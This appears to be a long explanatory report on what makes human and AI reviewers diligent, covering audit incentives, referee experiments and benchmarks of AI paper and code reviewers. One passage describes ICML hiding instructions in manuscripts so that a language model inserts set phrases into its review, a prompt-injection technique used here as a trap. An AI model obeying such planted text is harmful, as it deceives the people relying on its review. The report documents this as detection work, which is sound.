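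In Calboreanu's main study, Claude agents audited the 7,152 lines of instructions for a system of AI agents nine times, with fixes after each round, and found 15, 8, 12, 2, 8, 1, 4, 1 and 0 defects. Repetition alone may not explain these results, because the audit itself changed along the way, and Calboreanu settled on the final checklist only afterwards. In the first two rounds, the auditors read one file at a time, so they could not have noticed that two files contradicted each other. All five mismatches in the data passed between the audited agents turned up in the fourth round or later, after the auditors had begun comparing files. For example, one agent produced a field called "priority_score" while the next expected "fix_priority". Nobody tested how many of the 51 defects a single reading of all the files would have found.

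Every system missed seven of the deletions in Litvak's papers, and adding more runs or more models did not catch them. In one paper, Litvak had removed the details of the preregistration (a plan for the study published in advance) and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and published only the one that worked. No remaining sentence was wrong, so a reviewer had to think to ask what was missing. A required question about unreported measures, like the narrow questions that helped novice referees, would probably have exposed the gap.

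In Dong's study, changing the instructions did about as much as repeating the review. Adding a one-sentence instruction to "find what the visible tests do not cover" raised the number of defective programs flagged in a single reading from 10 to 25 out of 56. This gain of 27 percentage points compares with 19 from seven extra readings on the larger set of programs. The reviewer may also have become more likely to object to any program, defective or not. In a larger comparison, changing the rulebook raised detection by 31 points and false alarms by 21.

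To catch some defects, a reviewer would have had to ask the author what the program should do. Models from three families never flagged 57 of Dong's 110 defective programs. Two AI raters later judged that the written specification was ambiguous about the intended behavior in 44 of these. A careful programmer might have noticed the ambiguity and asked. Repeated passes can replace that care when reviewers notice the problem some of the time, but not when they all make the same assumption on every pass.

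## How pay, inspection and accountability change reviewers' effort

Checklists, training and second reviewers mostly change where people look and what they recognise, but they don't give a bored auditor a reason to care whether the accounts are wrong. Organisations try to give reviewers that reason by paying for good work, inspecting it, or holding them accountable for it. In the best field experiment this worked very well, but it relied on an independent check of the reviewers' answers, which journals and software teams usually lack.

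### Paying for the part that shows

Reviewers' effort is hard to pay for because employers can see only some of it. In their economic theory paper *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) note that the tasks in a job compete for the same attention. A bonus for one task makes people work harder at it but draws them away from tasks that earn no bonus. One of their examples is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect this to make teachers try harder, while critics expect teachers to drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

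Suppose an auditor on a fixed salary has ten hours for a file and spends six on the listed steps and four following up anything odd. The firm can count completed steps but not suspicions pursued. If it pays a bonus for each step, the auditor may spend nine hours on the steps and only one on following up. The audit would then be worse at finding fraud, even though the firm's records would show more completed steps.

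Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best contract can be a fixed wage, even if the employer can measure one task well and the employee would respond strongly to a bonus for it. The harder the other tasks are to measure, the weaker the bonus should be. But a fixed wage works only if people do a reasonable job without a bonus, so an employer who chooses it still relies on conscientiousness.

The theory also suggests two other solutions. One is to split the job, so that one person does the measurable work under strong incentives and someone else does the rest. For example, a journal could pay an assistant for each manuscript checked for missing information and leave the referee to judge the methods. The other is to remove the rewards for whatever competes with the neglected task. An audit firm that wants its staff to pursue suspicions could judge them less on whether they finish within the time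 budget.

### Changing who pays and who checks

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute must have an outside firm audit them every year. The auditors visit three times, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that already had many rules. Audit teams needed particular degrees, had to renew their certificates every two years, and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three consecutive years, and auditors who filed false reports risked losing their certificates.

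These rules did not produce honest audits. The plants chose and paid their own auditors. They paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480), although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost around 40,000. Some auditors evidently never took the samples. Overall, the auditors reported that only 7% of dust readings from boiler chimneys were over the legal limit and that 73% were between 75% and 100% of it. When independent engineers measured dust at the same plants soon afterwards, 59% of the readings were over the limit.

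Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the auditors' incentives at a randomly chosen half of 473 plants. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not shop for a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings (back-checks), usually within a couple of weeks.
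- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants seem to have cut their emissions most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group also account for part of the difference in average pollution. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks that difference to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings were genuine.

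Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. The firms may have sent different employees to the two groups of plants, but they probably didn't send all the honest ones to the same group. Whether auditors did the work apparently depended a great deal on who paid them and who checked their work, not only on their character.

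The experiment can't show how much each part contributed, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Each part probably depended on the others. Without back-checks, a well-paid auditor could still have taken a bribe, and without random assignment, auditors would still have won clients by being lenient. The pollution levels auditors reported jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but something else could have changed at the same time.

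The bonuses mostly avoided the problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom describe, because they rewarded accurate answers rather than hours worked or forms completed. But paying for accuracy requires someone who can find the right answer independently. An engineer can measure a chimney again, but a journal that uses a second referee to check the first will get another list that leaves out most of the errors. A software company could plant known errors in its code and pay reviewers for the share they found, but reviewers might then learn to look for the kind of error the company likes to plant.

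The auditors in Gujarat also knew how to measure pollution, but they mainly lacked a reason to measure it and report the result. Better incentives would help much less with a reviewer who reads every line and fails to recognise the flaw.

### Doubts that come to nothing

Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, which can discourage auditors from asking awkward questions. *Auditor Skepticism and Client Ill Will* reports an experiment in which highly sceptical auditing made clients resentful. They became more likely to recommend switching auditors and supplied less evidence.

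Auditors' own supervisors can discourage scepticism too. Suppose an auditor rightly investigates 20 unusual figures and finds innocent explanations for 19 of them. The supervisor sees one success and 19 delays. *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues, 2019) found that evaluators rewarded staff whose appropriate scepticism uncovered a misstatement and penalised staff whose equally appropriate scepticism uncovered nothing. The study confirmed a 2016 finding by Brazel and others, and an attempt to reduce the bias failed. Earlier studies by the same group found that supervisors withheld rewards even from auditors who had obtained the supervisors' approval before investigating.

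Most audits contain few serious errors, so an auditor judged in this way learns that suspicion usually does the auditor more harm than good. The obvious remedy is to reward appropriate scepticism even when it leads to no findings. In *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*, Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer (2021) tested this with 112 experienced auditors. All were asked to imagine that they had recently investigated something, at some cost, without finding a misstatement. Half were told that their supervisor had evaluated them well for it, and the others that their evaluation was middling. The auditors then examined the sales of a company that reported growth even though other figures, such as its number of customers, were falling.

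The auditors with the good evaluation were less likely to call for further investigation. They seem to have regarded the reward as luck that was unlikely to be repeated, and decided not to take the chance again. They were no worse at recognising a problem, and saw that the worst discrepancies contradicted the company's claims, but they didn't act on them, and the reward made them less willing to tell their manager.

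Follow-up experiments suggest that auditors learn this caution at work. According to NC State's *Study Highlights Challenges of Encouraging Skepticism in Financial Statement Auditors* (2021), 36 more auditors reacted the same way, but the reward increased scepticism among 52 accounting graduate students. In the last experiment, with 71 students, the increase was larger among those who learned that their supervisor consistently supported such investigations. Nobody has shown that consistent support would do as much for experienced auditors, although those who said supervisors had rewarded them in the past were more motivated to be sceptical.

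Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer also surveyed 127 supervisors, who gave better evaluations for appropriate but fruitless investigations if they expected their own superiors to do the same. A firm would probably have to change what it rewards at several levels at once, and maintain the change long enough for staff to believe it.

Another approach is to change what auditors have to justify. In Kim and Trotman (2015), *The comparative effect of process and outcome accountability in enhancing professional scepticism*, some auditors expected to justify their final judgment and others the process they used to reach it. Those who expected to justify the process were more sceptical, and the improvement was greater among novices than among more experienced auditors.

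An auditor who has to defend only the conclusion can pick a safe one and look for support. If auditors must defend their process, they have to explain how they dealt with contrary evidence. The supervisor can then judge that process as well as whether the suspicion turned out to be right. But Kim and Trotman measured scepticism, not errors found. A supervisor who asks about the process may also still mark down an auditor who went over budget.

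### Inspecting the auditors

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects some of the large firms' audits every year for failures to follow its standards. Its most serious findings, called Part I.A deficiencies, are mostly cases in which the firm gave an opinion without enough evidence to support it. The accounts may still be correct, as the PCAOB (2026) points out in its report on Deloitte. Inspectors found deficiencies in three of the 64 Deloitte audits they reviewed.

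The combined rates for the "Big Four" firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) have changed remarkably quickly:

| Year of inspection | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency | 12% | 16% | 26% | 26% | 20% | 8% |

The figures up to 2024 come from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*, and the latest from Flook's *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (2026). In 2025, Deloitte and EY each had a rate of 5%, PwC 9% and KPMG 13%. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33%.

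It seems unlikely that these rates simply measure diligence, because the Big Four would then have become twice as careless between 2020 and 2022 and three times as careful by 2025. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the odds that the latest fall was due to chance at 1 in 14,000, and raises the question of whether auditors improved or inspections changed. The PCAOB has not identified any new audit technique or staffing model that would explain the fall. *PCAOB finally publishes first audit inspection reports of Canadian accounting firms* (Ellis, 2026) reports that the regulator had its leadership replaced and its budget cut in the year before the results came out, amid pressure from the Trump administration to deregulate.

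There is some evidence that audits really improved. The deficiency rate for all inspected firms had already fallen from 46% in 2023 to 39% in 2024, according to the PCAOB. Inspectors still found serious faults in a third of the audits they examined at BDO and Grant Thornton. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that they found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025, so they hadn't stopped looking. But a deficiency rate, like a code reviewer's defect count, also falls when inspectors miss or excuse more faults.

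*Research Insights Auditor Professional Skepticism*, from the International Federation of Accountants, describes a 2015 survey by Westermann and colleagues in which auditors said that inspections and internal reviews of working papers increased scepticism, while tight time budgets and excessive documentation reduced it. Inspectors rely heavily on what auditors write down, so the threat of inspection may also encourage some of the excessive documentation.

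### Faster referees

Journals can easily see when a referee's report arrives, but not how many errors the referee missed. The best-known experiment on incentives for referees therefore provides much more evidence about speed than about quality. In *What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?* (2014), Raj Chetty, Emmanuel Saez and László Sándor randomly divided 1,500 referees at the Journal of Public Economics into four groups. The first had the usual six weeks to submit a report and the second had four. The third also had four weeks and received $100 for meeting the deadline. The journal told the fourth group that it would publish their turnaround times.

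The shorter deadline alone reduced the median time from 48 days to 36, although referees faced no penalty for missing it. The cash payment cut about another eight days. Publishing turnaround times had a smaller effect, but it was strongest among tenured professors, who responded less to deadlines and money.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument suggests that rewarding speed should reduce quality. Chetty, Saez and Sándor found little or no such effect, but they judged quality mainly by the length of referees' reports and whether editors followed the recommendations. A referee who skimmed the methods could write a report of normal length with a recommendation the editor accepted. The experiment had no seeded errors, so it could not show whether the faster referees missed more.

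Many reviewers for AI conferences also submit papers to them, and some conferences have begun to punish reviewers by rejecting those papers. In 2025 the computer vision conference CVPR rejected 19 papers because their authors included reviewers it considered highly irresponsible. In 2026 the machine learning conference ICML rejected nearly 500 papers linked to reviewers who had used a language model after agreeing not to. The organisers caught them by hiding instructions in the manuscripts that made a model include particular phrases in its review.

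Such penalties presumably discourage people from abandoning their reviews or pasting in a chatbot's answer. But ICML's trap would not catch a reviewer who skims the paper and writes a bland review by hand. Both conferences applied their rules without a randomly chosen comparison group, so the number of rejected papers measures how many offenders they caught, not whether anybody read more carefully.

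### Care among colleagues

Alami and Ernst (2024), in *Understanding the Building Blocks of Accountability in Software Engineering*, interviewed 12 software professionals about what makes them feel answerable for their work. Some of the pressure was formal, such as bonuses and the threat of a missed promotion. The rest came from the engineers' own standards, their wish to protect their reputations, and a feeling that they owed their colleagues the care they received from them. Code review can strengthen these motives because it puts a programmer's work in front of people whose opinion matters to them.

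Twelve interviews can't show that such feelings lead reviewers to find more errors, and people may prefer to describe their motives this way. But if the engineers are right, organisations can influence diligence without measuring it. For example, a manager could appeal to a reviewer's pride by arranging for a respected colleague to see the review.

*Engagement in Code Review* (Alami, Cassee and colleagues, 2025) describes how 20 engineers responded to reviews of their code from two or three peers and one from ChatGPT 4o, a model that is now well out of date. Criticism from peers provoked emotions that the engineers had to manage, for example by discussing the comment, avoiding it or becoming defensive. The model's polite comments were easier to take but required more mental effort, because they were long and sometimes ignored the context.

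The prospect of embarrassment could be one reason authors are careful, even if they may find criticism more pleasant without it. In a related study of 16 engineers by Alami and others, peer review turned individual responsibility for code into shared responsibility, and bringing in a language model as reviewer disrupted this. A model doesn't have to answer to the team for a bug it approves. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, summarise the problem as a challenge to "reciprocal accountability".

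### Reviewing code that nobody wrote

Reviewers usually learn which colleagues forget edge cases and which ones test everything. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander et al., 2026) argues that it is much harder to learn what to expect from a language model, whose competence is uneven and partly random. Reviewing AI-written code also loses some of the other benefits of review, such as mentoring the author.

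Reviewers say that they respond by being stricter. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries the same questions about human-written and AI-written changes. About 61% said they required more evidence for the AI-written ones, and other answers pointed the same way:

| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Would block approval if still uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Would accept their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence | 28.5% | 55.2% |
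| Would pause the review if ownership was unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

The second row suggests that reviewers rely more on working through the code themselves. The survey also found that fewer of them considered test coverage sufficient for AI-written changes. If reviewers actually do work through the code more, that would be an increase in diligence.

Experiments are less encouraging. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and others in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision labelled as written by a human or an AI. The label had no detectable effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. In a laboratory study by Tang and others, 28 students increased some kinds of effort when checking code, and did somewhat better, when they knew a language model had written it. Perhaps reviewers are more suspicious of AI-written code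 in general than of the particular change they are reviewing. The survey also asked about whole changes in a shared project, and reviewers may feel more responsible for those than for an isolated revision in an experiment.

Reviewers also seem more willing to make an effort when a person takes responsibility for the code. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) report that practitioners were willing to review an AI-written change if it was limited in size, came with a clear reason and evidence of testing, and had a person who would answer questions and look after the code later. Without these, they were more likely to postpone or reject it. This is partly a matter of fairness, since an agent can produce in minutes a change that takes a reviewer hours to understand.

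Records from GitHub, the main site for sharing code, give conflicting evidence about how carefully people review AI-written changes. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that over half of the AI-written changes that projects accepted in mid-2025 had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for human-written changes. Projects may have learned from bad experiences, or started giving agents more important work that needed a review. But Yu and others, whom Agarwal and colleagues cite, followed individual reviewers and found that they approved more AI-written code and commented less as they got used to it.

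Rahman and colleagues cite a study of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects, in which 118 had a policy on AI and 74% of those policies required a human to be involved. It is less clear who that human should be. According to Agarwal and colleagues, 40.1% of AI-written changes were examined only by the developer who had asked the agent to write them. AI-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

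## What required steps change in AI critics

Developers can rewrite an AI critic's instructions, give it tools, or build a scaffold that forces particular checks to run, but they can't pay it or appeal to its reputation. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, more detailed instructions usually helped models find more errors, sometimes several times as many. Forcing a check to run helped most clearly when the check gave the model new information.

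### Separating instructions, tools and required steps

The most detailed evidence comes from Zubeldia and colleagues, who tested 12 reviewers on their 357 planted errors. They chose the reviewers so that comparing certain pairs would isolate the effect of one feature.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each reviewed every paper twice, each time in a single call without tools. One prompt was a one-sentence request for a referee report, and the other was 978 lines of instructions compiled from those that Skepthical's components follow. Any difference between the two sets of reviews shows the effect of the instructions.

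Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, received the same one-sentence request and Skepthical's full instructions. It could also run Python and computer-algebra software, and download papers from the preprint site arXiv. Comparing it with a single call to Claude shows what the tools add.

Skepthical divides its instructions among four modules, all of which have to run. One extracts the paper's main equations and tests them with computer algebra, another recalculates its numbers, and a third downloads cited papers and compares them with the claims they are cited to support. The fourth looks for general problems, such as contradictions between sections. Comparing Skepthical with Claude Code should show what required steps add, but Skepthical also combines models from all three companies, which could explain some of the difference.

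These are the shares of planted errors that each reviewer found, with margins of error of roughly 5 to 9 percentage points either way:

| Reviewer | Astrophysics, one-sentence request | Astrophysics, full instructions | Machine learning, one-sentence request | Machine learning, full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
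| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Code | 28.8% | 61.0% | 34.4% | 73.3% |
| Skepthical | – | 70.6% | – | 76.7% |

The other three reviewers were systems that anyone can use. One, a small model fine-tuned on about 79,000 conference reviews, found under 2% of the errors in either field, so learning what reviews look like apparently didn't teach it to find mistakes.

All three companies have since released stronger models, so these detection rates are probably out of date. The differences between set-ups may have changed too.

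### What the instructions changed

The choice of model mattered most. Given the same one-sentence request, GPT-5.5 found about five times as many errors as Gemini. When every model had the same full 978 lines of instructions, the gap between these two narrowed from 49 percentage points to 24 on astrophysics and from 53 to 30 on machine learning, mainly because Gemini improved. Psychologists expect a similar effect in people in strong situations, where rules reduce the differences between individuals. But large differences between the models remained.

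The instructions hardly helped GPT-5.5 on astrophysics papers, but it gained 17 points on machine learning papers. Much of the difference comes from citation errors, such as a sentence that misreports a cited paper's result. With the instructions, GPT-5.5 found 58% of these errors in machine learning papers, up from 29%, but only 18% in astrophysics papers, down from 22%. Without tools, the model could judge a citation only from what it remembered of the literature, and the models seem to know the machine learning literature better. Instructions can make a model check a claim against its memory, but this doesn't help if it doesn't remember the cited paper.

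The instructions had a larger effect on Claude Code, which went from 28.8% to 61.0% on astrophysics. With the one-sentence request, it read the paper and replied without writing any scripts, whereas with the full instructions it wrote and ran 21 multi-line Python scripts over 60 reviews.

With the one-sentence request, Claude Code found significantly fewer errors in both astrophysics and machine learning papers than the same model did without tools, perhaps because a coding agent's default settings favour short answers. With the full instructions, tools raised detection in the astrophysics papers from 79% to 91% for numerical errors and from 55% to 71% for mathematical errors. They made no significant difference on the machine learning papers, which contained less for a script to check.

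The full instructions also made Claude Code work for longer. Its median review took 8.7 minutes instead of 1.4 and cost about five times as much. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra inference-time compute. Zubeldia and colleagues didn't test whether Claude Code would have done as well with the short request if it had worked for just as long.

### Fetching the cited papers

The strongest evidence for required steps comes from the 45 citation errors in the astrophysics papers. Skepthical found 21 of them (46.7%), while Claude Code with the full instructions found 12 (26.7%). Claude Code could have downloaded the cited papers, but according to the logs it never did. The instructions also encouraged it to use the Wolfram mathematics software, but it never did and used Python for its calculations instead.

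Skepthical's mix of models could explain some of this lead, but probably not most of it. Its citation module uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare claims with the cited papers. The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro found only 11% of the citation errors when it had the full instructions but no access to those papers.

A breakdown of Skepthical's reviews also suggests that it found more errors because it fetched the cited papers. Its citation module identified 11 of the 21 errors it found, and the other 10 appeared only in other parts of the reviews. The better reviewers found about 10 of the 45 errors without reading the cited papers. The breakdown is rough because Claude did it in a single pass.

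Skepthical still missed more than half of the citation errors, mainly because it never selected the affected claims for checking. The module chooses one claim for every 10,000 characters of the paper, up to ten, and then up to three more that look suspicious. The scaffold guarantees that the chosen claims get checked, but a model still has to choose them. Checking every claim would presumably catch more errors, but it would cost more.

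On machine learning papers, required retrieval gave Skepthical no advantage. It found 53% of the citation errors, compared with 60% for Claude Code and 58% each for Claude and GPT-5.5 without tools. Zubeldia and colleagues estimate that a reader who knew the field could have spotted 14 of the 45 errors, such as a famous method credited to the wrong authors, without opening the cited paper. In astrophysics this was true of only four errors. But this difference accounts for only about a quarter of the models' improvement over astrophysics when working without tools. The rest probably reflects their greater familiarity with machine learning research.

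Required steps can also do worse than an agent that chooses its own checks. In astrophysics, Claude Code, which chose its own checks, found 41 of the 45 numerical errors, while Skepthical, which follows required steps, found 36, a statistically significant difference. Skepthical's module for checking numbers recalculates a number only if two models independently select it. Most of the numerical errors that this module missed were in statements it never selected.

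The required mathematical checks contributed even less. Skepthical found 31 mathematical errors in the astrophysics papers, but its mathematics module identified only seven. The rest were found elsewhere in the review, mostly by models reading each paper as a whole.

### How much a short list achieves

The full instructions name the kinds of error and explain in detail how to look for them. To find out which part matters more, Zubeldia and colleagues wrote a 471-word prompt that only names the kinds of error. It lists citations, numbers, mathematics and consistency for the reviewer to examine, with a brief example of each.

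This short list produced most of the improvement. For Claude Code, it accounted for 24 of the 32 points gained on astrophysics and 32 of the 39 gained on machine learning. This fits a 2023 study by Liu and Shah, which used 13 papers. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 in that study struggled to find flaws when asked for a review but did better when asked specifically for errors. Human code reviewers also found far more vulnerabilities when told to look for security problems.

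However, the list named the same four kinds of error that the experimenters had planted. A real paper may contain another kind of error, which a reviewer working from this list might be less likely to notice. For example, the benchmark doesn't cover missing controls or inadequate experiments.

GPT-5.5 with the short list found almost as many errors as Skepthical, but a much larger share of its complaints about the unaltered papers were false:

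| Reviewer | Errors found, astrophysics | False-positive rate, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning | False-positive rate, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence request | 60.5% | 8.7% | 63.9% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5, short list | 68.9% | 17.1% | 76.1% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.5, full instructions | 61.3% | 3.4% | 81.1% | 13.0% |
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 2.8% | 76.7% | 4.0% |

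Most of the extra false positives on astrophysics papers concerned mathematics. A model that has to look for mathematical errors seems to report some that aren't there, unless it also has detailed instructions on what counts as one. But detailed instructions didn't reliably reduce false positives. On machine learning papers, the three models without tools had about the same range of false-positive rates with the full instructions (12% to 23%) as with the short list (11% to 21%).

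Skepthical's main advantage therefore seems to be that its complaints are more trustworthy. Only 3 of its 106 complaints about the unaltered astrophysics papers were clearly false, and 4 of its 99 about the machine learning papers. But these counts may be too low, because Zubeldia and colleagues used Skepthical's own mathematics module to judge whether mathematical complaints were false. If the module wrongly rejects an equation during the review, it may well reject it again when judging the complaint. The AI judges that assessed the general complaints also often disagreed with each other. Skepthical cost $2.41 and took 24 minutes per paper, compared with about $0.55 and 2 minutes for a single call with the full instructions.

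The full instructions also roughly halved the number of general remarks that models made about the unaltered papers, which was a loss because these remarks were rarely wrong. GPT-5.5 made 131 complaints about the machine learning papers with the one-sentence request, 12 of them false. With the full instructions it made 69, nine of them false. Its false-positive rate rose because sound complaints fell by a larger proportion than false ones. An author who wanted broad advice might have preferred the review from the one-sentence request.

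### Working through a paper in stages

Other experiments tested scaffolds that make a model go through a paper piece by piece. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compared a single prompt with OpenAIReview, an open-source reviewer (not an OpenAI product) developed at the University of Chicago, where three of the paper's four authors work. The scaffold splits the paper into passages and has the model apply a fixed list of checks to each one. The model also sees the neighbouring passages and a running summary of the definitions, equations and claims so far.

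The scaffold improved all six models tested on 24 papers from eight fields. GPT-5.5 went from finding 59.8% of the planted errors to 71.6%, and Claude Opus 4.7 from 54.3% to 68.1%. Weaker models often gained more. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, went from 31.0% to 55.8%. Nguyen and colleagues ran all the models without their reasoning modes, so the scaffold may have helped more than it would have with reasoning turned on.

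Most of GPT-5.5's improvement came from finding more errors in the text. It found 85% of the flaws in experimental design or analysis with the scaffold and 67% without it. For small changes to equations, such as a reversed sign, detection rose only from 46% to 47%. This is a little surprising, since going through the paper passage by passage should make it harder to skip an equation. The model probably had trouble recognising these errors even when it checked the equations that contained them.

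The largest real-world use of a staged AI reviewer was at AAAI-26, a major AI conference. The organisers produced an AI review for each of 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under $1 per paper (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). These reviews supplemented the human ones and gave no scores. The conference took submissions in 2025 and used computing credits donated by OpenAI, so the results come from an older generation of models.

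The AAAI system examined each paper in five stages: its story (how it sets out the problem), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. The model could run Python in the evaluation and correctness stages and search the web in the significance stage. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it.

To test the system, Biswas and colleagues had a model plant 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference. A single prompt found 43% of them, and the full system found 64%. The gain was largest for errors in the story, where detection rose from 35% to 67%. Each stage was better than the other four at finding its own type of error, which suggests that having the model focus on one subject at a time changes what it finds.

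But the staged system also made many more passes over each paper than the single prompt did. Repeated passes can help even when the instructions stay the same, so several ordinary reviews might have found some of the same errors. Biswas and colleagues did not compare the stages with an equal number of ordinary reviews or measure false alarms on the benchmark.

### Errors that never reach the final review

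A scaffold can also lose errors that a model has already found. In the AAAI test, the significance stage identified 53% of the errors about a paper's significance, but the final reviews mentioned only 45%, a loss of at least 13 errors out of 154. The system may have dropped them when it combined the findings of all five stages into one review.

Something similar may explain why two of the reviewers that Nguyen and colleagues tested did badly. One, an open-source system called "coarse", assigns a separate agent to each section of the paper, then has an editor remove duplicates and weaker comments. It found fewer of the planted errors than a single prompt to the same model, for all four models tested both ways. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it found 20.7% and the single prompt found 31.0%. The other, a commercial product called Reviewer3, found 26.5%. Both systems usually give the author only five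 to ten comments per paper, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that counting planted errors is unfair to systems designed to select the most important problems.

In a test by Xi and colleagues, models ranked the passages they considered most likely to contain a serious error. The best model, GPT-5, included the planted error among its first three passages in 19.2% of cases and among its first ten in 39.1%. Limiting it to three comments would have hidden about half of the planted errors it included in its first ten.

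Even the 39.1% is low for a direct request to find errors. One reason is that Xi and colleagues deliberately made the test hard. They used two models to plant errors that would undermine a paper's main claims, then discarded the errors that the same model could find again. In the set planted by GPT-5, this and the other filters removed about 95% of the original errors. The test is therefore a better measure of performance on difficult errors than of how many mistakes GPT-5 would find in an ordinary paper.

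Asking for a full list of issues also helped in code review. In *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation*, Sun, Guan and colleagues (2026) had a model review 1,438 changes to Go programs. They counted a review as successful if one of its comments led another model to make exactly the correction the human developers had made. The reviewing model succeeded in 17.2% of cases when it reported only the most important issue, and in 21.8% when it worked through a list of defect types and reported everything it found.

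This improvement is modest, given that the longer reviews contained about three comments each instead of one. Reviews also score higher when they agree with the human developers, who may have missed other errors. Even the developers' comments succeeded in only 36.1% of cases.

Showing the model the rest of the function and similar code from the same project raised its success rate to 25.6%. Adding definitions and other uses of the same names brought no further gain. Sun and colleagues suggest that extra context can distract a model from issues it would otherwise catch.

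### False alarms and pressure to find fault

Longer lists of comments give authors more to read, and many of the comments may be wrong or trivial. When Nguyen and colleagues offered OpenAIReview to the public, users liked 407 comments and disliked 283. An AI judge attributed 39% of the dislikes to false positives, 17% to trivial points and 15% to unreasonable demands for detail. Users voted on only 2.5% of the comments, so these figures are a poor guide to how often the comments were wrong.

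AAAI's authors and reviewers had similar complaints. In the survey, they rated the AI reviews better than human ones at identifying technical errors, but also more likely to overemphasise minor issues and to contain technical errors themselves. Among the conference's reviewers and senior committee members, 49% agreed that the AI review had missed points a human would probably have caught, and 14% disagreed.

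One remedy is to require a second pass that tries to refute each complaint. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker in which GPT-5 lists possible mistakes in a paper, then checks each one again to remove false positives. The researchers examined 316 of the remaining complaints about 60 published papers and confirmed 263, a false-positive rate of 17%. In a separate test, the checker found 60% of 90 planted errors. They didn't report results without the second pass, so it is unclear how many false alarms or real errors that pass removed.

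Requiring a reviewer to justify its verdict can make the review worse. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models whether short programs did what their descriptions required. The first version of the prompt asked only for a yes or no, the second also asked for an explanation, and the third asked for a yes or no and, if the answer was no, an explanation and a corrected program.

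OpenAI's GPT-4o rejected far more working programs when a longer prompt required it to explain and fix any faults as well as give a verdict. On one set of 164 problems, it wrongly rejected 43 correct programs (26%) when asked only for a verdict and 120 (73%) with the longer prompt. The longer prompt also reduced the number of faulty programs it accepted from four to zero.

The other models' results changed less on these problems, but all of them rejected more correct programs with the third prompt than with the first. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rejection rate, for example, rose from 26% to 36%. All five models are older than Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and newer models may be less susceptible.

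The prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation, so writing out reasoning in the explanation probably didn't change the verdict. The third prompt's long instructions on what to do if the program is wrong may have made a fault seem more likely. A human reviewer might react similarly to a form with half a page of blank space under "defects found".

Jin and Chen also classified the reasons the models gave for 4,190 wrong rejections. Almost half were claims that the program's logic was wrong, often without an input on which it would fail. Another 14% relied on requirements the models had invented.

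Jin and Chen reduced these false alarms by adding a step that a plausible explanation couldn't satisfy. When a model rejected a program and proposed a correction, the scaffold ran both versions on a set of tests. If the original passed and the correction either behaved the same way or failed, the scaffold reversed the rejection. On the same 164 problems, this cut GPT-4o's wrong rejections from 71% to 23%, while the share of faulty programs it accepted rose from zero to 1.8%.

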